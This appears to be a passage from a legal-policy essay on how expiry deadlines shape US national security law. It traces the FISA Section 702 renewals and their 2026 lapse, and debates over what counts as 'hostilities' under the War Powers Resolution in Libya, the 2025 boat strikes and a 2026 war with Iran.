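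Under Section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote certifications that set out procedures for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching what the agencies collected. The surveillance court could approve each certification for up to a year but did not review individual targets. Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* lists the approved subjects as counterterrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and the international drug trade. The government estimated that it had 349,823 targets in 2025.

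Those targets also talk to Americans. The agencies keep the messages, and the FBI can search them for a particular American's communications without a warrant. Almost every renewal fight has been about these searches.

In December 2012 Congress extended Section 702 for five years without changing it. The Senate rejected Wyden's request for an estimate of how many Americans' communications intelligence agencies had collected. Six months later the public learned from Snowden's documents how the agencies used the law.

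The next renewal, in January 2018, ran to the end of 2023. The previous deadline had given reformers a vote and a new rule, which required the FBI to get a court order before reading Americans' messages in a small class of criminal investigations unrelated to national security. Elizabeth Goitein, who directs the national security program at the Brennan Center, told Congress in written testimony that the FBI never complied with that rule in the six years it applied (Goitein 2026).

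After a four-month extension, Congress renewed Section 702 again in April 2024. A proposal to require warrants for searches about Americans failed in the House in a 212–212 tie. To win over Republican holdouts, House leaders cut the renewal from five years to two. The law made 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026). It required FBI agents to record their reasons for searching and get approval from a supervisor or attorney, and it required the Justice Department to audit the searches. Most of these procedures were already in place, according to the Brennan Center. The law also expanded the surveillance power by widening the definition of the companies that must help.

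### Whether the deadlines produced real review

Two legal scholars examined this record in 2013, before the lapses of 2015 and 2026. Emily Berman concluded in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* that end dates on counterterrorism laws had mostly failed to produce the serious reconsideration their supporters promised. John Ip compared several countries in *Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation* and found the results more mixed. Expiry did have an effect in Canada, where Parliament voted 159 to 124 in 2007 against extending two powers from its 2001 terrorism law, preventive arrest and compulsory questioning before a judge. Parliament restored both in 2013.

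The American renewals up to 2012 fit Berman's conclusion. Members of Congress can't properly review a program if most of them don't know what it does. Congress faced several deadlines for section 215 between 2006 and 2011, and none led to the disclosure that the NSA was collecting the country's phone records.

The change in 2015 resulted from both Snowden's disclosures and the expiration deadline. The disclosures led a majority to want to end bulk collection, but the proposals of 2013 and 2014 failed even though the program was by then public and widely disliked. The majority succeeded in 2015 because section 215 was about to expire. Without the disclosures, Congress would probably have extended the section much as it had in 2011.

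The bulk collection program might have ended even without the deadline. On May 7, 2015, a federal appeals court in New York held that section 215 had never authorized it. The judges did not order the NSA to stop, partly because the law was about to expire and Congress was already debating it. If Congress had renewed section 215 with the same wording, the courts might still have ended the program. Obama could also have ended it by no longer seeking the necessary orders, which the surveillance court renewed about every 90 days. The deadline probably brought the change sooner and made it more secure, since a statute also binds later presidents.

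The surveillance court may have done more than the renewal deadlines to curb improper searches under Section 702. Its judges repeatedly criticized the FBI for such searches, and the FBI had begun tightening its rules before the 2024 renewal. The FBI counted 119,383 searches about Americans in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published by the news site anoni.net. An approaching deadline gave the FBI another reason to reduce improper searches, so the court's effect can't be neatly separated from the deadline's.

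The totals also leave out some searches. In August 2024 Justice Department officials learned that agents were using a filtering tool to find Americans' messages and that these searches were not being counted. The department later decided that each use of the filter was a separate search, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reported that the FBI now records them that way. Uncounted searches may therefore explain some of the apparent improvement between 2022 and 2024.

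Courts also disagree about whether these searches need a warrant. According to Brookings, a 2019 appeals court ruling and a trial judge's decision in December 2024 supported the argument that they do, but the surveillance court has rejected it. Congress has left the question open at each of several deadlines.

### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. If every Democrat opposed him, the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, could lose no more than two Republican votes and still win. He postponed a vote in March and again in April, then lost two House votes in one night.

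| Date | Chamber | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 17 | House | Five-year renewal with some new limits | Failed, 200 to 220 |
| April 17 | House | 18-month renewal without changes | Failed, 197 to 228 |
| April 17 | Both | Extension to April 30 | Passed |
| April 29 | House | Longer renewal with new limits and an unrelated ban on a government digital currency | Passed, but had no chance in the Senate |
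| April 30 | Both | Extension to June 12 | Passed, with a House vote of 261 to 111 |
| June 5 | Senate | Procedural vote on a further extension | Failed, 47 to 52 |
| June 11 | House | Extension to July 2 | Failed, 198 to 218 |

The five-year plan lost votes from both sides. The Washington Examiner's *The weekslong FISA battle that ended in an overnight defeat* (2026) reported that some Republicans thought the plan's limits were too weak, while others on the intelligence committee wanted no limits at all. Jim McGovern, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the plan's warrant language only repeated existing law, which already lets the FBI ask a judge for a warrant if it has probable cause. The plan would not have required the FBI to get one before searching the Section 702 data.

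The House bill of April 29 would have required attorneys to approve targeted reviews of Americans' information and made deliberate misuse punishable by up to five years in prison. Michigan Public's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) said Republican hardliners ensured the bill's failure by adding the digital currency ban. The Senate instead sent back the extension lasting until June 12.

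By early June a three-year renewal of Section 702 with moderate changes seemed possible. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance agency, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had used his housing post to pursue mortgage fraud investigations against Trump's critics, and Democrats who normally supported Section 702 refused to renew it while he led the intelligence agencies. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, proposed barring the heads of other agencies from holding the intelligence post at the same time. The proposal failed on a 49 to 49 tie, Roll Call (2026) reported. Soon afterwards the Senate blocked the Section 702 extension, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*.

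On June 11, the House rejected a three-week extension, with 19 Republicans joining nearly every Democrat in opposition, according to the Washington Examiner's *House votes down FISA patch, risking first-ever lapse* (2026). House leaders had used a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds vote, but the bill did not get even a simple majority. Senate Democrats blocked one-week and three-week extensions. Both chambers then left Washington, and Section 702 lapsed at the end of June 12.

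Fox News' *Dem senators line up behind FISA renewal despite differing concerns* (2026) reported that Trump later said he would not sign a renewal unless Congress tied it to the SAVE Act, which would require proof of citizenship and photo identification to vote. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames the lapse on that demand. But *World Cup, America 250 face new risk with spy law lapse* (Reilly and Tiron, 2026) describes Trump demanding unrelated policies and delaying a permanent replacement for Pulte in the week after the lapse, so his demands may have done more to prolong it than to cause it.

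The sunset clause gave Democrats leverage over an appointment they otherwise had little constitutional power to stop. Privacy advocates and Democrats opposed to Pulte could together block a renewal without agreeing on a replacement. This resembled ordinary bargaining over a bill one side needs more than the careful second look that supporters of sunset clauses promise, although many Democrats did fear that Pulte would misuse the surveillance data.

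### Why collection continued

The surveillance continued after the lapse because the court had approved new certifications on March 17, 2026, and the grandfather clause keeps them in effect until they expire. Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027 Even if the Statute Lapses* (2026) explained this before the vote, in response to claims that the program would "go dark" on June 12. In 2024 the government had also obtained a yearlong approval shortly before the April deadline. If the executive renews its certifications shortly before the power expires, it can keep collecting for most of a year afterward.

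The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the government's written directives to companies remain valid, as does the companies' protection from lawsuits for obeying them. If a company refuses, the government can ask the surveillance court to compel it, with fines starting at $250,000 a day.

The court had dealt with a similar case in 2008, after Yahoo refused to obey directives under the Protect America Act. The law lapsed while the dispute was in court. The judge held that the grandfather clause preserved both the directives and the court's power to enforce them, and ordered Yahoo to comply. A higher court upheld the order without discussing that issue. The Brennan Center says Congress later strengthened the clause. In 2014 another company refused to comply with Section 702 directives, and according to the ACLU, a civil liberties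 group, the court again ordered it to obey.

Warner said on June 17 that the companies were cooperating "so far". A later refusal might not become public for some time, because the court hears these cases in secret. The public did not learn Yahoo's name until 2013, five years after the ruling.

The court's order of March 2026 is also secret. Two senior senators asked the administration to declassify it within 15 days, but by early December the government had not published it. Wyden (2026) told colleagues in June that he had described the court's findings in a classified letter, and urged them to read it before voting. As in 2011, members faced a renewal deadline while important information about the program was secret.

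The certifications run out on March 17, 2027. If Congress has not acted by then, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It could hardly obtain hundreds of thousands of these orders, and many current targets would not meet the standard. Agencies could still collect some of the same communications outside the United States under presidential orders, but they could not compel American companies to help.

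The executive might also try to do more on its own authority. On June 6 the Republican chairs of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies prepare for the lapse and suggested drafting an executive order "if necessary" to fill the gap. The suggestion has a precedent in the warrantless program Bush ran on his claimed constitutional powers and the 2001 AUMF. Such an order would be harder to carry out now, since companies that helped without a valid statute or court order would risk lawsuits.

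### Security officials and civil liberties groups

Intelligence officials mostly argue that Section 702 is too valuable to risk losing. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from it. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* includes warnings from the administration, among them one from General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that losing or reducing the authority would increase the risk to American forces.

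Such statements are a strong argument for keeping the power in some form but a weaker one against an end date, because most members who oppose an unchanged renewal also want to keep collecting foreigners' communications. Officials also have a reason to exaggerate what a lapse would do. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, points out that the Justice Department acknowledged to Congress in April 2024 that collection could continue under existing certifications.

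Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could reduce to zero. Companies might wait for a court order before handing over data, and the agencies could miss something in the meantime. The brief trouble in February 2008 shows that this can happen. Goitein answered that the court has 30 days to resolve such a challenge and would probably need much less time, since it has already reviewed the statute.

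Civil liberties groups value the deadline because it gives them a chance to win changes that Congress would otherwise ignore. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in June that Section 702 should end unless Congress requires a warrant for searches about Americans (EFF 2026). Wyden wrote that searches in the category that includes politicians, activists and journalists had more than tripled in 2025, and that the FBI would not explain why. Stewart Baker, another former NSA general counsel, told Congress in January that requiring a new warrant for information the government had already collected lawfully would be a mistake.

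The groups have not won the warrant requirement in any renewal, but they have come closer. The 2024 vote was a tie, one vote short of passing, and Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Wyden told Sledge (2026) that he had never felt so close to real reform.

Supporters of Section 702 reached the same conclusion and tried to renew it before the new Congress meets. Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat in line to chair the House intelligence committee, argued for a renewal in the final weeks of the old Congress because, he told *The Hill*, "it's going to be a very different 702" in early 2027 (reported in Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wanted to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which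 Congress nearly always passes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 25 other groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate and vote.

Congress had not restored Section 702 by December 4. If it does not do so before the new members take office on January 3, they will have about ten weeks to act before the certifications expire.

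## 2011 to 2025: air and drone strikes and the meaning of "hostilities"

The 60-day clock starts only when American forces enter hostilities, so its start can be disputed, unlike the date on which Section 702 lapsed. In 2011 the Obama administration decided that its bombing in Libya did not amount to hostilities, partly because Americans were in little danger. In 2025 the Trump administration used a simpler version of that argument for air strikes on boats.

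### Libya, 2011

In March 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's army was advancing on the rebel city of Benghazi, and the UN Security Council authorized force to protect civilians. American and allied forces began bombing on March 19. Obama reported to Congress on March 21, so the 60-day limit fell on May 20. NATO had taken full command by April 4, but American forces were still taking part on May 20, without authorization from Congress.

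On June 15, the White House (2011) sent Congress a report that gave its legal explanation and described the American role. Allies had flown three quarters of the more than 10,000 sorties since the end of March, and the great majority of the bombing missions. The United States supplied nearly 70 percent of the intelligence and most of the refueling. But American aircraft still attacked Libyan air defenses, and Predator drones fired at ground targets. Morrison (2011), in *Libya, "Hostilities," the Office of Legal Counsel*, cites a newspaper count of about 60 strikes by warplanes and 30 by drones between the handover and late June.

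Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this position before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on June 28. He confirmed that the executive still accepted Harmon's 1980 opinion that the 60-day limit was generally constitutional, and he did not claim that the president could ignore it. In *Libya and War Powers*, Koh (2011) argued that "hostilities" was ambiguous and that four features of the operation, taken together, kept it outside the limit.

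| Test | Koh's account of Libya after the handover |
|---|---|
| Mission | American forces supported a NATO operation to protect civilians, under a UN resolution |
| Exposure of US forces | No casualties, no ground troops and no sustained exchanges of fire |
| Risk of escalation | Little chance of a wider war with large ground forces or heavy American losses |
| Military means | Mostly refueling and intelligence, with limited strikes and a tiny fraction of the bombs dropped over Kosovo |

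Koh added that he might have reached a different conclusion if any of these features had been missing or present to a different degree, so low risk to American troops was not enough by itself.

Koh's account of the mission is hard to reconcile with the White House report, which warned that an American withdrawal would seriously weaken the operation and probably lead other countries to leave. Koh could answer that the law concerns what American forces do, not how much their allies need them. His historical argument is weaker. He cited Lebanon, Grenada, Somalia and the Tanker War as cases in which earlier administrations had found no hostilities, or had not applied the time limit, even though Americans were under fire. But Congress had rejected the administration's view on Lebanon in a law that Reagan signed.

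### The dissent in 2011

Caroline Krass, the acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel, and Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, disagreed with Koh and advised Obama that the operation amounted to hostilities. According to a press account that Morrison quotes, Attorney General Eric Holder backed Krass, and her office thought the drone strikes were hostilities too. Obama sided with Koh and the White House counsel, Robert Bauer.

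Goldsmith (2011), in *President Obama Rejected DOJ and DOD Advice, and Sided with Harold Koh*, objected to how Obama made the decision. Normally the Office of Legal Counsel collects the views of other agencies and gives an opinion, which the president can overrule but rarely does. This time the White House collected the competing views and Obama chose among them. Goldsmith thought a president who decides a legal question this way will be strongly tempted to uphold his own policy. Morrison was cautious about reports that probably came from leaks, but he noted that the administration had relied on the office's opinion when it started the bombing.

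Obama could have followed Krass's advice without abandoning NATO. According to Lawfare's *Liveblogging Session 7*, Charlie Savage, the *New York Times* reporter who revealed the dispute, later said that Krass and Johnson thought the United States would no longer be in hostilities if it stopped firing missiles. American forces could have continued refueling and gathering intelligence while the allies did the bombing. Obama needed Koh's argument mainly to keep using American strike aircraft and drones.

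Congress was as divided as it had been over Kosovo. On June 3 the House rejected a resolution to withdraw from Libya, 148 to 265, and passed a nonbinding resolution, 268 to 145, that criticized Obama for failing to give a "compelling rationale" (as quoted by RFE/RL) for the operation. Three weeks later it voted 123 to 295 against authorizing the operation and 180 to 238 against a bill to restrict its funding. Koh could quote leaders of both parties who said that Obama had complied with the law. One of them, the Republican speaker John Boehner, soon changed his mind and warned Obama that he would be in violation unless he got authorization or withdrew.

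The Senate Foreign Relations Committee came closest to settling the question. It approved a bill to authorize the operation for up to a year, and added a statement that the American activities, including support flights and drone strikes, "constitute hostilities within the meaning of the War Powers Resolution". The full Senate never voted on the bill. NATO ended the operation on October 31, more than five months after the 60-day limit.

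### The boat strikes, 2025

On September 2, 2025, the American military bombed a small boat in the Caribbean and killed 11 people. Lawfare reports that two of them survived the first strike and were clinging to the wreckage when a second strike killed them. The Trump administration said the boats it attacked were smuggling drugs and that the people on board were "narco-terrorists".

Trump reported the first strike to Congress on September 4 and relied only on his constitutional powers, so the limit fell on November 3. By November 2 the military had carried out 15 strikes in the Caribbean and the Pacific and killed 65 people, according to Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*.

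A few days before the limit, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told selected lawmakers that the strikes did not meet the definition of hostilities, as Lyngaas reported in *Justice Department tells Congress Trump doesn't need its approval for military strikes*. In 2011, the same office reportedly concluded that drone strikes in Libya were hostilities.

The administration's reasoning, an official told Roll Call (2025), was that even at its broadest the law had been understood to apply to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". In a statement in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements*, the official said that drones launched from ships did most of the firing, and that the ships were too far away for anyone on the boats to endanger the Americans. The strikes continued after November 3. By August 2026, 67 strikes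 had killed at least 223 people, by Lawfare's count.

The Senate voted on the campaign before and after the limit. On October 8, it rejected a motion to take up a resolution to stop the boat strikes, 48 to 51. The administration was also threatening to attack Venezuela, and on November 6 the Senate rejected a resolution against unauthorized hostilities within or against that country, 49 to 51. Republicans Lisa Murkowski and Rand Paul voted for both measures.

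Only one of Koh's four tests, the exposure of American forces, clearly favored the administration in 2025. The United States was running the campaign itself, without a UN mandate, and the campaign consisted mainly of lethal strikes. The risk of escalation was substantial, since American warships were gathering near Venezuela. On January 3, 2026, American forces attacked the country and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The official's argument treated the exposure test as sufficient on its own, although Koh had said that his conclusion depended on all four.

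### The text and the 1973 record

Koh's best argument from the text rests on the word "introduced". The clock starts when the president introduces forces "into hostilities", and from this Koh inferred that Congress was mainly concerned with the danger to Americans sent into a threatening situation. But the law does not say that the forces must be at risk. Section 5(b) requires the president to end "any use" of the forces he has reported, and the stated purpose of the law is to ensure that the "collective judgment" of both branches applies when forces enter hostilities. That purpose covers the decision to attack another country as well as the safety of the attackers.

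The legislative history gives Koh some support. Senator Jacob Javits, a principal sponsor, did not want a fixed definition, and told a House hearing that it would be up to the president to decide whether a situation qualified. The House committee had called "hostilities" broader than "armed conflict", but Koh replied that it gave no clear direction on what either term meant.

That is hard to accept, because the committee had expressly included confrontations in which no one had fired yet. A definition that broad should also cover repeated lethal attacks. Just Security notes that Clement Zablocki, one of the law's main authors in the House, credited the Nixon administration's insistence on bombing Cambodia with helping the bill pass. It would be odd if a bill that passed partly because of a bombing campaign had left out air strikes.

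Both administrations also said that the United States was in an armed conflict. In his written answers to Senator Richard Lugar, *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh* (2011), Koh confirmed that American forces were in an armed conflict in Libya for purposes of international law. He called this a separate question from whether they were in hostilities under the War Powers Resolution. Chesney (2011), in *Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR*, thought that Koh had difficulty in his testimony with the objection that an armed conflict involves hostilities. The Trump administration told Congress in October 2025 that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels.

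A term can mean different things in international and domestic law, so Koh's distinction is possible. But it is convenient for a president, who can claim an armed conflict to get wider permission to kill while denying hostilities to avoid the 60-day limit. In an armed conflict, soldiers may kill enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, which they generally may not do in peacetime.

The executive's 1975 letter to Congress supports the Trump administration more, because it defined hostilities as active exchanges of fire, and bombing people who cannot shoot back is arguably not an exchange. But the letter mentioned a serious risk to American forces only in its definition of *imminent* hostilities. Forces needed to meet only one of the two definitions, so the letter did not require danger to Americans in every case.

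Later presidents did not read it that way either. Just Security lists several attacks from a safe distance that presidents reported as hostilities:

- Clinton's cruise missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998
- Obama's strikes on Houthi radar sites in Yemen in 2016
- Trump's strikes on the Syrian government in 2017 and 2018

These reports contradict the claim that the law, even at its broadest, had never covered strikes that posed no danger to Americans. They are weaker evidence that those presidents would have accepted the 60-day limit for a long campaign, because each operation ended quickly and calling it hostilities had no practical consequence for the president.

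Trump's report of September 4, 2025 is more awkward for his administration because the only reporting requirement that fits a strike on a boat in international waters is section 4(a)(1), which starts the clock. The law's two other reporting requirements concern troops in foreign countries.

### Fighting without risk

Under the Trump administration's reading, whether the clock starts depends on whether the enemy can hurt Americans. Congress therefore has less say when the fighting is more one-sided, and a president could bomb a weak opponent for years without starting the 60-day clock.

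During the Libya campaign, a Cato Institute article summed up the White House's position as a rule that attacking people who cannot strike back does not count as hostilities. In January 2012 the political scientist Peter W. Singer argued in the *New York Times* that presidents now needed approval only for operations that sent people into harm's way. Just Security warned in 2025 that the new theory would exempt a broad range of common military operations. The Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying group, argues in *Efforts to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution and the Meaning of "Hostilities"* (2026) that the Constitution's framers left the president only a limited power to use force in defense, with no exemption for attacks that were unlikely to harm Americans.

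The drones over Libya and the Caribbean still had human operators. An autonomous weapon, which can select and attack targets without an operator, could remove even those people from the area of the fighting. If danger to American personnel is the only test, a campaign fought entirely by such weapons might never start the clock, however many people it killed. Koh's version would give Congress more grounds to say the clock had started, since a robotic air war on the scale of Kosovo could fail his tests for escalation and military means.

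Even a drone strike launched from a distance can endanger Americans, because an enemy with missiles or allied militias can retaliate against American ships and bases. Once such retaliation becomes likely, the executive's own 1975 definition of imminent hostilities should apply. The case for the exemption is therefore strongest when the targets, like the boat crews, cannot retaliate.

Presidents have not needed this argument for drone strikes on al-Qaeda. Koh told Lugar that the 2001 AUMF already authorized those strikes, so the clock did not apply to them, however "hostilities" was defined. The narrow definition matters when a president wants to attack an enemy that Congress has not authorized him to fight.

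The executive's definition of "hostilities" can also weaken the fast-track procedure that members use to force votes, because that procedure applies to resolutions removing forces from hostilities. Just Security predicted that the executive might use its definition against such resolutions. Senate Republicans soon used a similar argument against a resolution on Venezuela. On January 8, 2026, five days after the capture of Maduro, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to take up the resolution, which opposed further unauthorized force there. On January 14, with Vice President JD Vance casting the deciding vote, it decided 51 to 50 that the resolution did not qualify for fast-track treatment because American forces were not then engaged in hostilities in Venezuela.

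### Proposals to define hostilities

The National Security Powers Act, which senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders introduced in 2021, would define hostilities as any situation involving lethal or potentially lethal force by or against American forces, even if that force is remote or intermittent. One-sided drone strikes would plainly count. So would strikes by an autonomous weapon that the military had deployed, although naming such weapons in the text would leave less room for dispute. The bill would also shorten the 60-day limit to 20 days and cut off money for operations that continued without authorization.

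In 2008 a commission led by former secretaries of state James Baker and Warren Christopher recommended repealing the War Powers Resolution and replacing the term "hostilities" with "significant armed conflict", which would require consultation and a vote in Congress. The new term would cover combat operations that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, so it would not depend on whether Americans were in danger. But the commission made exceptions for limited reprisals against terrorists and for acts to prevent crime abroad, and a president could argue that the boat strikes fall under either exception.

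Congress has already used broader wording for reports. Anderson describes a 2023 amendment that requires the president to report any incident in which American forces are involved in "an attack or hostilities", whether they are attacking or defending. The requirement applies only if Congress has not authorized the incident and the older rules do not already require a report. A drone strike is an attack even if nobody can shoot back. If Congress put the same words into section 4(a)(1), the strike would also start the 60-day clock.

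## 2026: the war with Iran and the 60-day limit

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Congress had not authorized the war. President Trump sent his 48-hour report on March 2, so the 60-day limit fell on May 1. Goldsmith, writing in Executive Functions, calls the conflict the largest and most consequential American military action without congressional authorization since the Korean War. By late September, it had killed 18 American service members and wounded more than 800, according to ABC News' *Senate again fails to adopt Iran War Powers Resolution despite growing criticism* (2026). The United States still had 50,000 service members deployed in the region. Given these casualties, Trump could hardly claim, as Koh had about Libya, that Americans were in little danger.

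### The letter of May 1

Trump had expected the war to last four to six weeks. On April 7, after 38 days, he ordered a two-week ceasefire, which he later extended. But on April 13 the US Navy began blockading Iranian ports, and on April 19 the destroyer *Spruance* fired several rounds into the engine room of an Iranian ship, the *Touska*, before marines boarded it.

On May 1, the day the 60-day limit expired, Trump wrote to Congress that American and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since April 7, and that the hostilities that began on February 28 had therefore "terminated". He also called the threat from Iran "significant" and said the military was adjusting its forces in the region to meet it. He did not use the 30-day extension for withdrawing troops. He, the vice president and the secretary of state had recently called the War Powers Resolution unconstitutional, but he did not rely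 on that claim in the letter.

Three days later the military started Project Freedom, an operation with 15,000 service members to help merchant ships through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. Anderson writes that in the first two days Iranian forces reportedly attacked the Americans more than ten times and the Americans fired on Iranian vessels. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the operation "separate and distinct" from the bombing campaign. Trump suspended it on May 6 at the request of diplomats trying to arrange a peace deal, but some exchanges of fire continued.

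### The ceasefire argument

The best case for Trump's letter is that Congress set the limit to stop unauthorized fighting within 60 days, and the bombing stopped after 38. If the two countries had made peace on April 7 and the Americans had gone home, nobody would say that Trump broke the law on May 1. A ceasefire is a less complete version of that outcome. Section 5(b) requires the president to end the use of force he reported, and what Trump reported in March was a campaign of strikes. If the truce failed, he would owe Congress a new report and face a new deadline. A rule that ignored truces would also give a president no legal benefit for ceasing fire, and might force him to withdraw the troops who were keeping the truce in place.

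Goldsmith supports this with Reagan's separate reports on the Tanker War and Obama's claim that the Libyan campaign was too limited to count as hostilities. On April 7 the fighting with Iran nominally fell well below the level of the Libyan campaign. Project Freedom also resembled the tanker escorts of 1987, which the Reagan administration did not consider hostilities.

Even so, Goldsmith and Anderson both reject the argument, because Section 4(a)(1) also covers situations where "imminent involvement in hostilities is clearly indicated by the circumstances". A pause in the shooting therefore does not by itself stop the clock. The same reasoning applied to the Tanker War.

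The facts make it hard to deny that hostilities were imminent. A blockade works only if ships believe that the navy will fire on those that ignore it. By early May the Americans had turned back 45 merchant vessels and disabled one with gunfire. On April 19 Trump threatened to destroy every power plant and bridge in Iran unless it made a deal, and the American force in the region grew after the truce began. Trump's May 1 description of the Iranian threat seems to meet even the executive branch's 1975 definition of imminent hostilities, which is a serious risk to American forces from hostile fire.

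By May 8, the administration had not publicly filed the report that its theory required. If the blockade or Project Freedom was a new operation, Trump had to send Congress a new report, and if it was part of the old one, the original 60-day clock was still running. Earlier presidents who wanted to treat clashes as separate reported them separately, but Trump's last public report was from March 2.

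Goldsmith concedes that Congress left "hostilities" vague and that government lawyers looking for a loophole could disagree with him. He also accepts that Reagan's tanker escorts slightly support Trump's position. But Reagan used his reading of the word to avoid reporting an operation at all, whereas Trump used it to keep forces in place after reporting a war. A real settlement followed by a drawdown would also have stopped the clock under Goldsmith's reading, which addresses the worry about giving presidents credit for a truce. If troops had to stay to protect the truce, Trump could have asked Congress to authorize that.

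### How H. Con. Res. 86 passed

Opponents of the war forced votes in both chambers, but with different measures. The House has a fast-track procedure only for concurrent resolutions, which the president cannot veto. The Senate has a reliable one for joint resolutions, which he can. These were the main votes:

| Date | Chamber | Measure to end the fighting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 16 | House | Concurrent resolution, H. Con. Res. 40 | Failed, 213 to 214 |
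| April 30 | Senate | Joint resolution, S.J. Res. 184 | Failed, 47 to 50 |
| May 19 | Senate | Motion to take a joint resolution, S.J. Res. 185, out of committee | Passed, 50 to 47 |
| June 3 | House | Concurrent resolution, H. Con. Res. 86 | Passed, 215 to 208 |
| June 23 | Senate | H. Con. Res. 86 | Passed, 50 to 48 |
| June 24 | Senate | Procedural vote on a joint resolution | Failed |
| July | House | Concurrent resolution, H. Con. Res. 89 | Passed |
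| July | Senate | A similar resolution | Failed |
| September 15 | House | A third resolution | Passed, 220 to 204 |
| September 24 | Senate | H. Con. Res. 89 | Failed, 49 to 50 |

Some Republicans preferred to authorize the war with conditions. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska wanted a joint resolution that allowed some use of force but required measures of success and criteria for leaving. The War Powers Resolution gives an authorization fast-track treatment only if a member introduces it at least 30 days before the 60-day limit. The deadline for this war was April 1, when the bombing was a month old and Trump was still promising a quick end. Senate leaders refused to treat Murkowski's proposal as eligible for fast-track treatment. On May 7 Tom Barrett introduced a similar measure in the House that would have restricted ground troops and required combat to end before August, but neither proposal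 became law.

House Republican leaders postponed a vote on H. Con. Res. 86 in May, apparently because they expected to lose, and the House passed it on June 3. The Senate was a bigger obstacle. Anderson (2026) recounts in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* that the House had passed three such resolutions before, on Somalia in 1993, Iraq in 2014 and Iran in 2020, and all three died in a Senate committee. In two cases, the committee's leaders apparently decided that the resolution did not qualify under section 5(c) because it used a verb other than "remove", the word in that section. Gregory Meeks, the New York Democrat who sponsored H. Con. Res. 86, used "remove" in its text.

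On June 23, Republican senators Murkowski, Susan Collins, Rand Paul and Bill Cassidy voted for the war powers resolution. Supporters had a majority because two other Republicans missed the vote. It was the first time both chambers had completed the procedure that Congress created in 1973. The White House said the measure had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026).

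The next day, after an angry meeting between Trump and Republican senators, the Senate rejected a joint resolution with the same aim. Unlike the resolution adopted the day before, which Trump could ignore, this one could have become law, though he would almost certainly have vetoed it. Two Republicans who changed sides said they wanted to give the administration room to negotiate, since the United States and Iran had signed a memorandum on June 17 that was supposed to extend the truce indefinitely.

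### The second 60 days

On July 7, after Iran attacked merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz, American forces bombed Iran again. Trump notified Congress in a letter dated July 10. Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026) reports that he described the strikes as "defensive" and "limited", relied on his constitutional powers, and left himself free to order more. The same day, he announced on social media that the ceasefire was "OVER". On July 13 he reimposed the blockade. The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026) describes the letter as the start of a new 60-day window.

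Trump's claim in July that a new 60-day clock had started was stronger than his claim in May that the clock had stopped. This time he filed a report, and a signed agreement separated the two rounds of bombing. He had apparently also lifted the blockade in between, since he had to reimpose it. Still, Roll Call notes that American and Iranian forces had traded fire on and off throughout the truce. They were also fighting in the same waters over the same unresolved dispute. Just Security calls the July claim an attempt to get around the statute.

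The new 60-day period also expired. The report on the July 7 strikes was due on July 9, so the sixtieth day was September 7. Counting from the date on Trump's letter would add one day, and a certified extension for withdrawal would have lasted until October 7. The blockade was still in force on September 7, and the two sides had exchanged fire a week earlier.

The administration seems to have let this deadline pass without a public explanation. The Associated Press' *House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026), which covers the vote held eight days later, mentions no new letter or legal theory. House Speaker Mike Johnson talked instead about a "new phase" in which allies would help stabilize the region.

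Trump's lawyers could have argued that the July hostilities ended too. *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* (Hurowitz, 2026) reports that the exchange of fire on August 31 was the first for a month. If it began a third round of hostilities, a third clock would have run until November 1, two days before the midterm elections. But if a month without fighting is enough to restart the clock, a president can avoid the limit indefinitely by pausing for a month before each clock runs out.

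### From September to December

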